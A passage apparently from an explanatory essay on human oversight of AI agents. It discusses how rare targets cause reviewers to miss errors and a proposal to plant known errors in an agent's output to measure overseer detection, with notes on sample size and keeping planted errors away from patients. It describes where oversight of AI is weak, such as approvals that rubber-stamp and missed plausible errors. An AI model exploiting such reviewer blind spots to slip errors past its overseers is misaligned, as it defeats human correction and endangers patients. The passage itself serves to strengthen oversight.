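The professionals in the Commission's experiment wanted to know how their decisions turned out, but the experiment didn't test whether such feedback would have improved those decisions. Laboratory studies of visual search provide better evidence. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the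 misses. These people were searching images, not checking an AI, so the method still needs to be tested with real overseers.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. The agreement rates in Utah can't measure this, because a doctor who approves everything will agree with the software even when it is wrong. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which Wolfe's results suggest should keep people more alert. No trial described here tested whether planting errors helps people catch real ones.

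An employer would need quite a few planted errors to estimate how reliably a reviewer catches mistakes. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, since a reviewer who spots an absurd dose may still miss a plausible one. The system must remove every planted error before it can reach a patient, even if the reviewer approves it.
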